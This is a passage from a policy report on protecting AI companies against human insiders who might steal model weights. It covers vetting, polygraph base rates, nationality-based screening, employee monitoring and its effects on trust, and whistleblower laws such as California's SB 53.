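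Among these documents, a newspaper report covers a few visible measures, a share prospectus covers risks, and a safety framework covers intentions, so a ranking of the companies based on them would mostly reflect how much each had chosen to publish. To compare the companies' defences against recruitment, an outsider would need to know how many people at each company can copy the weights, how often the company screens them, and how many suspicious contacts those people report.

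### What governments ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains some of the most specific official provisions on insiders. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, asks developers to name insiders among the threats their security should withstand. It also asks them to check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who can reach unreleased weights or the systems that control access to them, and to train staff to recognise and report insider threats.

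These provisions correspond to parts of RAND's SL3. They do not include the repeated screening at that level or the reporting of relationships at level 4 for insights. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are mandatory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

The US government's AI Action Plan, also from July 2025, recommended that defence, homeland security, commerce and intelligence agencies work with leading American developers to protect their innovations from threats including insiders. It did not set a standard for companies to meet.

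At the highest security levels, however, government cooperation may matter more than a rule. A company can pay for background checks and guards, but it cannot grant a security clearance or look up an employee's new acquaintance in an intelligence agency's files. RAND recommends counterintelligence support for SL4 only "if possible", because the company does not control whether it gets any. If Jensen Huang's testimony is accurate, even the head of Nvidia received no warning about a person whom American intelligence was watching, and an ordinary engineer at an AI company has less reason to expect one.

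## Personnel vetting: accuracy, base rates and effects on foreign-born staff

Personnel vetting means checking someone's identity, history, finances and contacts before hiring them or at intervals afterwards. It works best on facts that are already on record. An employer that inspects documents, interviews applicants in person and phones former managers on numbers it looked up itself has a good chance of exposing a false identity, the problem Anthropic described to investors. Company registers can reveal an undeclared job. A credit report shows debts, such as the $230,000 that Kevin Mallory owed when a recruiter wrote to him.

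But no check before hiring can find a relationship that hasn't started. Breitbach already worked for the chancellor's office when Söhler arranged to run into her. David Zheng was at GE when he received the invitation from Nanjing, and Linwei Ding had been at Google for three years when a Chinese start-up offered him a job. Vetting can also miss a relationship that began before hiring. Ana Montes had already agreed to help Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, which employed her for 16 years.

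### Repeat checks and reports of foreign contacts

The US government rechecks people to catch later changes. For decades it reinvestigated holders of top secret clearances about every five years. It has been replacing this with continuous vetting, in which computers search criminal, financial and other records throughout the year and alert an investigator to problems such as an arrest or an unpaid loan. RAND's proposal to screen staff with access to weights every six months falls between the two.

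More frequent checks help only if recruitment leaves a trace in the records, and a friendship usually doesn't. Payments might, but an employee whose handler pays off his debts looks like a better risk than he did the year before. Abouammo's first $100,000 went to a Lebanese bank account in his father's name, which an American credit report would probably not have shown.

Governments therefore also require staff to report their contacts. SEAD 3, a 2017 directive from the US director of national intelligence, requires people with clearances to report any continuing association with a foreign national that involves "bonds of affection, personal obligation, or intimate contact". That wording covers romance, friendship and patronage fairly well. Clearance holders must also report suspected approaches by foreign intelligence and most private travel abroad.

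Contact reporting still depends on an honest employee and a competent investigator. Knaupmeier reported Weissbach, but investigators cleared him because he was using a different surname from the one in their files. A rule about foreigners can also miss an American intermediary, such as the classmate who allegedly introduced Montes to Cuban intelligence.

Many researchers at AI companies come from abroad, so their "foreign contacts" include parents, school friends and former professors. If everyone reported every such tie, the security team would have thousands of harmless entries to read. A narrower rule could require staff to report contacts only for behavior such as asking about unpublished work, offering money or a trip, or wanting the relationship kept secret.

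### The polygraph and the Research Council's 10,000 employees

Some employers would like a test that reveals disloyalty directly. The best-known attempt is the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) is a scientific review requested by the US Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories.

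The National Research Council measured the polygraph's accuracy with an index that is roughly the chance that the test will rate a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. The median across 52 sets of laboratory results was 0.86. Almost all of these results came from questions about a specific incident, usually a mock crime. Screening is harder because the examiner doesn't know what the person might be hiding and has to ask vague questions, such as whether the person has ever revealed classified information.

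The committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than the research supports. The examiner can choose how suspicious a reading must be before someone fails.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass | Spies as a share of those who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
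| Set to spare loyal staff | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

At the second setting, the test classifies more than 99.5 percent of people correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. The committee concluded that polygraph screening gave the Energy Department an unacceptable choice and that federal agencies should not rely on it.

Aldrich Ames passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991 while he was selling secrets to Moscow, and Montes passed one in 1994. The committee worried that well-trained spies could learn to control their responses, although the research did not establish how often this works. According to CBS News, its chair, Stephen Fienberg, warned that trusting polygraphs too much could lead officials to neglect other precautions, such as periodic security reviews.

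The polygraph has some uses, since people may confess during a test and the prospect of one may discourage a would-be spy from applying. These effects come from believing that the machine works. The National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with an inert machine they think is real.

The errors may also affect some groups more than others. The committee cited evidence that truthful people can show the same responses as liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe they are guilty. An engineer from China might fail only because he knows that his colleagues suspect Chinese engineers.

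Congress later told the Energy Department to revise its programme in light of the study. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed ending polygraph screening as an option.

### Flagged staff at a company of 3,000

The same problem affects any test for something rare, including questionnaires and software that scores employees for risk. Let *s* be the detection rate, the share of recruited staff whom the test flags. Let *f* be the false-alarm rate, the share of loyal staff whom it flags, and let *p* be the base rate, the share of all staff who have been recruited. Then:

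share of flagged people who are guilty = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The top of the fraction counts the recruited people whom the test flags. The bottom adds the loyal people whom it flags by mistake. Take a company with 3,000 employees, three of them recruited, and a test with a detection rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent:

recruited staff flagged = 0.80 × 3 = 2.4

loyal staff flagged = 0.05 × 2,997 ≈ 150

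guilty share = 2.4 ÷ 152.25 ≈ 1.6%

The test flags about 152 people, of whom about two are guilty. The chance that at least one of the three recruited employees passes is about 49% (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49). If each case took two weeks, one investigator would need about six years to work through the list. Doctors can follow a rough screening test with a more accurate one, but the committee pointed out that no such second test exists for the polygraph.

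The figure of three recruited employees is hypothetical, because nobody knows the true number at any AI company. The test would flag about 150 people even if there were none, so the length of the list is little help in telling whether anyone has been recruited.

Reducing false alarms makes the most difference. The detection rate is 80 percent in every row of the table. The false-alarm rate in the first row, about 16 percent, comes from the committee's more sensitive setting.

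| False-alarm rate | Loyal staff flagged | Guilty share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 480 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 150 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 30 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 44% |

No test of character is likely to match the last row of the table. A check of a documented fact might, because few honest engineers have a forged degree or secretly run a company in Shanghai. Vetting can therefore work well against false identities but badly against disloyalty. Even when an investigator confirms a forged degree or a secret second job, that doesn't establish espionage, since people forge degrees and hide second jobs for other reasons.

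### What American law allows private employers to do

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from testing applicants or staff. One narrow exception lets an employer investigating a specific theft ask an employee it reasonably suspects to take a test. The government may use the polygraph, and its contractors' staff often have to go through government screening, as IT World Canada noted in its coverage of the 2003 study. An AI company therefore couldn't copy the Energy Department's programme on its own, and the integrity tests that RAND suggests at SL4 would have to take some other form.

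Credit checks are easier to run. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an employer to get the applicant's written permission and to provide a copy of the report before rejecting the applicant because of it. California bars employers from using credit reports for most jobs but exempts some that involve access to trade secrets, so a company there could probably run a credit check on an engineer who works with model weights.

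Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and a separate immigration law protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents against discrimination over citizenship status. Both have exceptions for some jobs where the government restricts who may do the work. But under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. A company may therefore have to treat staff differently by nationality when a federal rule requires it, but may break the law if it does so on its own initiative.

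### How many researchers are foreign-born, and what suspicion costs

No leading AI company seems to publish how many of its researchers were born abroad. The closest recent count is in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), which sampled more than 10,000 authors of papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, one of the field's most selective conferences. Fifty-seven percent earned their first degree in China and 13 percent in the United States. Many of the graduates of Chinese universities work in China, but their share of US-based authors has risen by four percentage points since 2022. The study doesn't record where authors were born or cover lab staff specifically.

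About 70 percent of college-educated technology workers in Silicon Valley were born abroad, according to Lawfare. Meta hired 11 prominent scientists when it launched its Superintelligence Lab in 2025. The economist Britta Glennon writes that all 11 were immigrants, and *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that seven were born in China. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 219 approvals for H-1B visas, a common work permit for skilled foreigners, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. This figure undercounts its foreign-born staff, since many immigrants hold other visas, green cards or American passports.

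The best evidence of how suspicion affects foreign-born staff comes from universities. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. It charged about two dozen academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Several prosecutions failed, including that of Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The department ended the programme in name in February 2022. *The China Initiative must end*, an editorial in *Science Advances*, objected that about 2,000 cases remained open.

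In *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues used the addresses on scientific papers to track where researchers of Chinese descent moved, and surveyed about 1,300 such scientists at American universities. A summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, reports that departures rose by 75 percent after the China Initiative began, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. In the survey, 61 percent had considered leaving the United States and 45 percent were avoiding federal grant applications.

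Most of the China-born scientists still intended to stay, so the 61 percent is not a forecast of departures. Worried people may also have been more likely to answer the survey, and China's universities were offering better jobs in the same years. Those jobs are a weaker explanation for the 45 percent, because a scientist who stays in America but won't apply for an American grant is probably trying to avoid the forms and investigators that come with it.

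A second study, of a different campaign, looked at research output. From 2018 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, investigated grant holders over undeclared foreign ties. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* found that scholars who had previously worked with colleagues in China published less in the life sciences afterwards, and that their work had less impact. Two of the 12 scientists interviewed had lost NIH funding for several years. Most of the others had faced nothing so direct but had become reluctant to start or continue projects in China, which some officials might consider a success. Monica Bertagnolli, the NIH's director, later acknowledged that the government's actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian and Asian American researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*.

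The size of these effects may not carry over to AI engineers, who mostly don't depend on federal grants as university scientists do. But AI engineers can change jobs more easily than professors can. The New York Times quoted Shunyu Yao, a researcher who left Anthropic, as saying that he strongly disagreed with its "anti-China statements" and saw no way to stay. This is a single case, and he was objecting to the company's public position rather than to vetting, but it shows that a researcher with other offers may leave over how an employer talks about his country.

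### The case for clearances

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for strict vetting in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to decide the military balance between states within years, and thought the leading laboratories protected their secrets little better than ordinary start-ups. He wanted researchers to hold security clearances and accept regular integrity tests, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. He thought companies could not reach this standard without the government's help.

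Aschenbrenner has also said that after he sent board members a memo on weak security, OpenAI's human resources staff called it racist to worry about Chinese espionage. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal in 2024. If his account is right, concern about discrimination can stop a company from discussing a real threat.

A clearance provides checks that no company can arrange. Government investigators can compare an applicant's contacts with intelligence files, and lying to them is a crime. The vetting also continues after hiring. The link to government files may be the most valuable part, because a company can't count on a warning about an employee's new friend.

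Security clearances normally go only to citizens, so a laboratory that required them for all research would lose many of its researchers. The investigation can also take months, while a rival can make an offer in a week. More than half of the American spies in Herbig's most recent group held a current clearance when they began spying. A clearance is therefore a poor reason to stop paying attention to someone, though this doesn't prove that clearances are useless, because nobody knows how many would-be spies they kept out or deterred.

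Others want something between a clearance and an ordinary background check. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that American laboratories can protect national security and keep recruiting the world's best researchers if they vet people according to risk. Anthropic appears to be moving in this direction. Constantin reported that the company says its vetting is strict and that it has hired people from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, in which they monitor its own staff.

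### Screening by nationality, or by access and conduct

Some campaigners would rather keep certain foreigners out. In October 2026 Humans First, a conservative-led group, proposed visa restrictions as part of an "America First AI Policy", according to *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026). A nationality rule costs little and is quick to apply. It also has some logic, since a state can more easily threaten someone whose parents live within its reach.

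Nationality, however, is a very poor test for identifying recruited staff. If 1,200 of the 3,000 employees in the earlier example are foreign nationals, and two of the three recruited employees are among them, a foreign national is three times as likely as a citizen to have been recruited. Excluding all 1,200 would remove two spies and 1,198 loyal employees, and leave the third spy in place. Only 0.17 percent of those excluded would be spies, about a tenth of the share for the imperfect test described earlier.

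Screening by access gives better odds. RAND's SL3 would let up to 100 people run their own code on the weights. If one of the three recruited employees were in that group, the same test would flag about six people there, and each would have roughly a 14 percent chance of being guilty:

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.05 × 99) ≈ 14%

This assumes that recruiters target people with access. That seems likely for weights, but less so for algorithmic insights, which many more employees know. Even if recruited staff were spread evenly through the company, the security team would have only about five cases in this group and could investigate each one properly. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, similarly advised AI companies in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) to begin by listing their proprietary data and who can access it.

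Employers can narrow their inquiries further by looking at conduct. A hidden second job, an undeclared payment or a false account of a trip is a better reason for an inquiry than a birthplace, and it applies equally to a citizen such as Mallory. Employers can also ask everyone with sensitive access whether anyone could put pressure on them or their families, which is the useful question behind the nationality rule.

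The United States tried something close to a nationality rule in June 2026. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the country and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026). Officials were worried about cybersecurity, not spying by staff, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Within three days, a group of security executives protested that the ban could help America's adversaries (ABC News, *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models*, 2026). The ban also raised fears at OpenAI of a wider crackdown on foreign talent, according to The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*.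 The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

Eighteen days is too short to show whether anyone left or any secret was safer. Over a longer period, exclusion could help the country it is aimed at. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that China has made recruiting foreign scientists a national priority while Washington has made it harder for companies to hire them. Researchers who go home take years of know-how with them, which is legal. A Hoover Institution and Stanford study, summarised in Hsiao's *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (2026), argues that visa curbs and export controls can no longer close the talent gap by themselves, because China now trains frontier researchers who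 have never worked abroad and is also drawing others back.

The Quincy Institute, which generally favours a restrained American foreign policy, proposes openness by default, with tighter controls in clearly defined sensitive areas. Work on frontier weights would surely qualify. Algorithmic insights are harder to classify because most of a laboratory's research involves them, so controls meant to protect them could cover the whole research department and would then no longer be targeted.

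### Disclosure without penalty

The most useful reports come from employees who have done nothing wrong yet, such as someone whose new girlfriend keeps asking about work, or someone a consultancy has offered $500 for a short paper. To encourage such reports, a company could promise that employees will not lose a job or a promotion just for reporting a relationship, a payment or even a small indiscretion, though the promise would not cover theft.

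The earlier cases offer some support for this. Lonetree's unreported affair left him with a secret to keep. Knaupmeier reported hers, kept her job, and later reported Weissbach's disappearance. Zheng might have told GE about his trip if the company had made reporting it easy, though he had also copied files without permission.

Some people would abuse such a promise. Mallory reported his Chinese contacts but hid what he had sent them, so a security team has to check what people report. It may also need to suspend someone's access during the check, which will feel like a punishment unless their pay and position stay the same.

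Foreign staff have an extra reason not to report suspicious contacts, because a report could reach the immigration authorities. Rahman reported that Anthropic has warned investors that the government might take "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" over the company's policy positions. An engineer on a visa who reads that may decide not to mention a call from an official from their home country. To encourage such reports, the company would have to say in advance which ones it passes to the FBI, and then follow that policy.

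Nobody seems to have measured whether such a promise brings in more reports at a technology company. A company could test this with little effort by counting reports before and after making the promise, although a rise might also mean that recruiters had become more active.

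## Monitoring employees: detection and effects on trust

An employer can learn about someone's past, debts and declared contacts through vetting, but it has to monitor its own systems to find out what employees are doing with its secrets now.

### From access logs to alerts

Insider-risk monitoring starts with records a company's computers already produce. They show when people log on, which files they open, which websites they visit, whom they email and when they plug in a storage device. A modern company also has chat threads, task tickets and proposed code changes.

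The simplest alert is a fixed rule, such as notifying the security team when anyone copies more than a set amount of data to a portable drive. Staff can understand such a rule and auditors can check it. A limit on lookups in Twitter's internal tool could have flagged Ali Alzabarah, who allegedly opened about 5,500 users' records in a single day. It would not have caught Ahmad Abouammo, who looked up only a few accounts on seven days and whose job included such lookups.

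The alternative is to compare each person with his own past. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) describes one common approach, in which developers train a model only on normal activity and then flag whatever doesn't fit. A basic version needs just an average and a standard deviation, which measures how much a person's days usually vary:

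score = (today's count − usual count) ÷ standard deviation

An engineer who usually opens 40 files a day, with a standard deviation of 10, scores 5 on a day when he opens 90. Many newer systems use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a day's activity into a few numbers and then reconstructs the activity from them. It reconstructs unusual days less accurately than ordinary ones, so the size of the error serves as the score.

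Honest work also produces high scores. Suppose a company with 3,000 employees tracks 20 counts for each of them and investigates every score above 3. If the counts followed a bell curve, about 0.135 percent of harmless readings would be that high:

3,000 × 20 × 0.00135 = 81 false alarms a day

The real number would probably be higher, because people meet deadlines, change teams and cover for colleagues. Developers therefore try to combine signals, giving a late logon little weight unless a large download follows it.

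### Trials on an invented company

Companies seldom share logs of real insider attacks, so researchers mostly test detection software on the CERT Insider Threat Dataset. Carnegie Mellon University created it by simulating an organisation's activity. In one widely used version, 1,000 simulated employees produce about 32.8 million actions over 17 months. Experts inserted 7,316 malicious actions by 70 of the employees, according to *Insight-LLM* (2025). A larger version has 99 malicious employees out of 2,000.

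*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports a trial on part of this data, covering 76,622 user-days (one person's activity on one day), of which 966 were malicious. A system of rules and thresholds raised 79.72 false alarms a day. A fuller system that correlated several kinds of evidence cut this to 6.32, which a small team could handle.

Another system in the same trial raised only 0.42 false alarms a day but caught almost nobody. The trial therefore also scored how well each system identified malicious accounts, using F1, a measure that is high only if a system catches most culprits and accuses few innocent people. This system scored 0.031 out of 1, and the fuller one scored about 22 times as much, or roughly 0.7. If the fuller system made both kinds of error equally often, a score of 0.7 would mean that it missed about three in ten culprits and that about three in ten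 of the accounts it flagged were innocent.

Accuracy alone would hide all of this, because software that never raised an alarm would have classified 98.7 percent of these user-days correctly. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) similarly argues that several common measures can obscure how much trouble false alarms cause when real cases are rare.

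Malicious insiders are much rarer in real companies than in the dataset, where they make up 7 percent of the staff. In the earlier example of a company with three recruited employees out of 3,000, the share is 0.1 percent, or 70 times lower. In the trial's most precise setting, which used only email, 22.5 percent of the flagged user-days were malicious. If malicious days were 70 times rarer and nothing else changed, that figure would fall to about 0.4 percent, or roughly one in 240.

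*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* calls the CERT data a real company's records, but they are synthetic. No employer seems to have published a field trial of insider threat detection software with a false-alarm rate, so nobody outside the companies that use it knows how well it works on real staff.

### Why a patient insider is harder to find

Glasser and Lindauer, who made the dataset, warned that synthetic data can show whether software finds well-defined anomalies but shouldn't replace real use, as *Signal Decomposition* notes. The dataset's malicious employees behave as the experts who inserted them expected. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) points out that the data contain no social engineering (manipulating people to gain access) and no thefts prepared in several phases. A system could do very well on this benchmark without having to find someone like Gabriele Gast. She was an analyst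 who photographed documents that her job required her to read, so the logs would have shown her opening her own files.

*Signal Decomposition* combines scores over time because malicious activity often falls into a few highly unusual periods. A handler may instead want the employee to spread the theft over many days that look normal. The engineer who usually opens 40 files a day would score only 0.5 if he opened five more, but over 250 working days he would open 1,250 extra files. A company can partly counter this by tracking running totals, or by capping how much anyone can take out, as RAND's monthly quota does. The cap is more dependable because it doesn't require anyone to guess the employee's intentions.

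Comparing people with their own past behavior also assumes that the past behavior was innocent. Ana Montes had agreed to spy before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, so a model trained on her first year there would have classified a spy's habits as normal.

Monitoring works better against insiders who are hurried or careless, as many are. It can also help after an arrest or a tip, when investigators need to know what someone took. Google did notice Linwei Ding's uploads after about a year and a half.

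### The critical path

Some security teams add information about people to the computer logs. Their best-known guide is the "critical path", which Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, set out in the CIA's journal in 2015. It has four elements, in roughly this order:

- **Predisposition:** a drinking problem, trouble getting along with others, past rule-breaking, or ties to people with hostile interests.
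- **Stress:** a death in the family, debt, or a bad performance review.
- **Concerning behaviour:** rows with colleagues, security violations or unreported travel.
- **A poor response by the organisation:** managers ignore the problem, investigate it badly or dismiss the person in a way that makes things worse.

The risk rises as these accumulate, but a good manager or a change in circumstances can take someone off the path. This is the model's most useful feature, because it means an employer can act before a crime occurs. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer whose employer fired him for spying on executives' messages. He hacked the company several years later, and said he did it because security staff had treated him rudely and humiliated him.

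The evidence comes mostly from people who were caught. In a 2010 study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 had problems with alcohol. In another analysis, 92 percent of insiders who gave protected information to a foreign government had at least one bad experience at work beforehand. Shaw and Sellers report that 80 percent of offenders in one study had already come to their employers' attention for lateness, arguments or security violations.

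Like Herbig's figures on debt and divorce, these figures lack a comparison with honest staff. If 70 percent of ordinary employees also have a bad review or a quarrel at work over a few years, 92 percent is only about 1.3 times the usual rate. Hindsight is also a problem, since Shaw and Sellers list as a concerning behaviour that Montes reportedly left an urgent Pentagon meeting during a crisis, which most people at the time would have seen as rudeness. They concede that the ability to predict who will harm an organisation is "not well established".

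The model also seems to fit angry volunteers better than people recruited by a friend or lover. Shaw and Sellers write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". But Margarete Breitbach seems to have been sociable and confident, and she spied because a man she loved asked her to. The model includes risky social ties, but an employer often learns of those last.

Shaw and Sellers suggest that investigators could give each employee points for the risk factors. These include immigration from places linked to an adversary and visits to family there, so an engineer who immigrated from China would start with a higher risk score than a colleague born in the United States. They also suggest that intelligence officers could use the same score to judge whether a foreign target is open to recruitment. A company that keeps such scores therefore has a list of its unhappy,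 indebted and lonely staff, which a recruiter who obtained it could use to choose targets.

### What monitoring does to the people under it

Most research on monitored employees is about supervising their work, not protecting against spies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) pooled 73 samples with 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 70. Both report correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

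| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 draft | Siegel and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Performance | 0.11 (on assigned tasks) | −0.01 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | No estimate | 0.09 |

The first column is provisional, because the journal version, *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2023), appeared later.

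These effects are small. If half of all employees felt stressed, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 55 percent of monitored employees and 45 percent of the others felt stressed, and a correlation of 0.19 would mean about 60 and 40 percent. Monitoring goes with more stress in both analyses, but their results differ on whether it improves performance. Siegel and colleagues think laboratory studies probably understate the effects at real workplaces.

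How an employer monitors staff seems to matter. In the 2020 draft, staff had better attitudes where monitoring was more open and less invasive, and monitoring without a stated purpose did not improve performance. Stress rose under every kind of monitoring with enough studies to assess.

In the draft, the correlation between monitoring and employees' attitudes was −0.20 when employers monitored to appraise performance or prevent losses. It was 0.05 when they monitored for administration or safety, though that figure comes from only three samples. Insider-risk monitoring could fit either category, so staff may react differently depending on whether the company treats them as suspects or as potential targets of a foreign intelligence service.

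None of this research deals with AI laboratories. Much of the fieldwork took place in call centres, where managers have long measured every call. AI researchers with more freedom and other job offers may object more strongly to monitoring, or may not care about a log of who opened the weights.

#### Does monitoring increase rule-breaking?

Thiel and colleagues argue that monitoring can cause the misconduct it is meant to prevent. Their Harvard Business Review article, reposted by EQ Consultants as *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, describes a survey of more than 100 employees and an experiment with another 200. The survey linked monitoring to more rule-breaking, but employers may monitor more where staff already break rules. To address that objection, the researchers told half of the participants in the experiment that they were under surveillance, and that half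 behaved worse. According to Fortune's (2022) summary of the explanation, people under surveillance shift responsibility for their conduct onto whoever is watching. The effect was weaker among people who felt their employer treated them fairly.

Other experiments found more mixed effects. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes a call centre that paid bonuses for pledges of money and deducted the false ones it detected. When researchers made the checks look weaker than they were, cheating increased, but a substantial number of workers did not cheat more. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, a field experiment, monitoring improved people's work only when the incentives were harsh, and it made them less punctual. It had no effect on theft, and 10 percent of participants stole something.

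Monitoring thus deters some people from the behavior it measures, but others resent the distrust and retaliate in other ways. None of these experiments tested anything close to espionage, which is far more serious than turning up late, so they don't show that access logs turn employees into spies. Employers have better reason to worry that resentful staff will be less inclined to tell the security team about a friend who asks too many questions.

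### Fair treatment as a defence

Carnegie Mellon researchers have proposed reducing insider risk by giving staff reasons to be loyal, an approach called "positive deterrence". It relies on perceived organisational support, which is employees' belief that their employer values their work, cares about their wellbeing and treats them fairly.

The Software Engineering Institute (2016) surveyed security and personnel specialists in a group that shares information on insider threats. One person from each organisation estimated how well supported its employees felt and how often they committed computer-related theft and sabotage. Each extra point of support, on a five-point scale, was associated with 1.04 points less misbehaviour. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.41 to 2.71 points less, so the direction of the relationship is clearer than its size. Fairness had a weaker relationship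 with misbehaviour, with a slope of −0.35.

Carnegie Mellon University's *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives in Reducing Insider Threat* (2017) reports a small study, with results from 23 of about 90 organisations, and only 22 percent of respondents answered every question. The same person estimated both support and misbehaviour, so a specialist who thought badly of his employer might have rated it poorly on both. Causation might also run the other way, with theft leading managers to treat staff more harshly. The institute also examined three cases of disgruntled insiders. All three felt unsupported by their employers, but only one had poor relations with colleagues, so good relations at work may not prevent betrayal.

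*Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* recommends fair pay, clear promotion criteria, help with personal problems and confidential grievance procedures, alongside ordinary controls. It describes the evidence for these measures as strong enough to act on now. That is too confident about espionage, because there is almost no direct evidence that the measures reduce it, but they cost little and have other benefits.

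There is also good reason to expect that helping employees with money troubles and grievances would make them somewhat harder to recruit. Dickson Yeo's handlers told him to find out whether targets disliked their jobs or had money troubles. An engineer who can get an emergency loan from his employer, or a fair hearing about a promotion, has less need of help from a recruiter posing as a friend. Such support would do less to stop someone acting out of love, or an engineer who wants his own company.

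### Private relationships

An employer can monitor its model weights closely without learning anything about an engineer's personal relationships. A conversation over dinner leaves no record on a company server, and messages on a personal phone don't pass through the company's network. To detect these relationships, the company would have to read private messages or follow employees outside work.

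A lab shouldn't monitor its employees' personal relationships, even if they sign a form agreeing to it. Their partners and friends have not agreed, and nearly all of them are innocent. The monitoring would also damage trust. In the 2020 draft by Ravid and colleagues, even monitoring at work had a correlation of 0.34 with employees feeling that their privacy was invaded, the largest for any outcome.

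The practical alternative is to monitor access to the weights instead of the employees themselves. A company can log every request to copy weights, require a second person to approve it, and ask staff to report suspicious contacts. This gives the security team a chance to stop a copy even if it never learns who asked the engineer for the weights.

### Staff who raise safety concerns

An employee gathering evidence that his company is hiding a danger can look a lot like a spy, because he is unhappy at work, opens documents outside his project, saves copies and talks to outsiders. Software that combines these signals would flag him, and a points system would raise his score. Shaw and Sellers list Chelsea Manning's leak of classified files to WikiLeaks alongside Benedict Arnold's treason.

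If staff know this, some may keep quiet about a safety problem. Their silence would also help a recruiter who poses as a journalist, as Nevo warned. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* summarises a later Carnegie Mellon survey in which specialists in insider risk also worried that too much control could infringe employees' rights and undermine trust.

American law gives AI employees some protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as developers publicly known to be above the computing threshold in January 2026. Newer models have probably put more developers above it since.

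California's new AI law bars retaliation against covered employees who report violations or "catastrophic risks". *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) describes these as risks that threaten 50 lives or $1 billion in damage. According to *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025), companies must post notices of employees' whistleblower rights, and the law protects reports made inside the company. Employees' reports are also exempt from public-records requests, according to a CalMatters summary of the bill.

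The law's main weakness is its narrow coverage. It protects people who work on risk assessment, safety management or incident response, the National Law Review reported. A state panel had recommended covering all employees, contractors and third parties, but late bargaining with industry made protection hard to qualify for, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An engineer who trains models may be the first to see a danger and still not be covered. Misusing monitoring against a critic would rarely threaten 50 lives, so a report about that might not qualify either.

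The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further, but it was still a bill in July 2026. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues reviewed it that month in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026). They thought the bill met most of the requirements for strong legislation, but might not protect outside evaluators who test models under contract, or employees who report violations of state AI laws.

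The Sarbanes-Oxley Act can also protect staff of listed companies who report shareholder fraud or breaches of securities rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. It may therefore cover an employee of a listed AI company who believes it has misled investors about safety, but it may not cover a colleague whose equally serious concern has nothing to do with investors.

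### Who watches the security team

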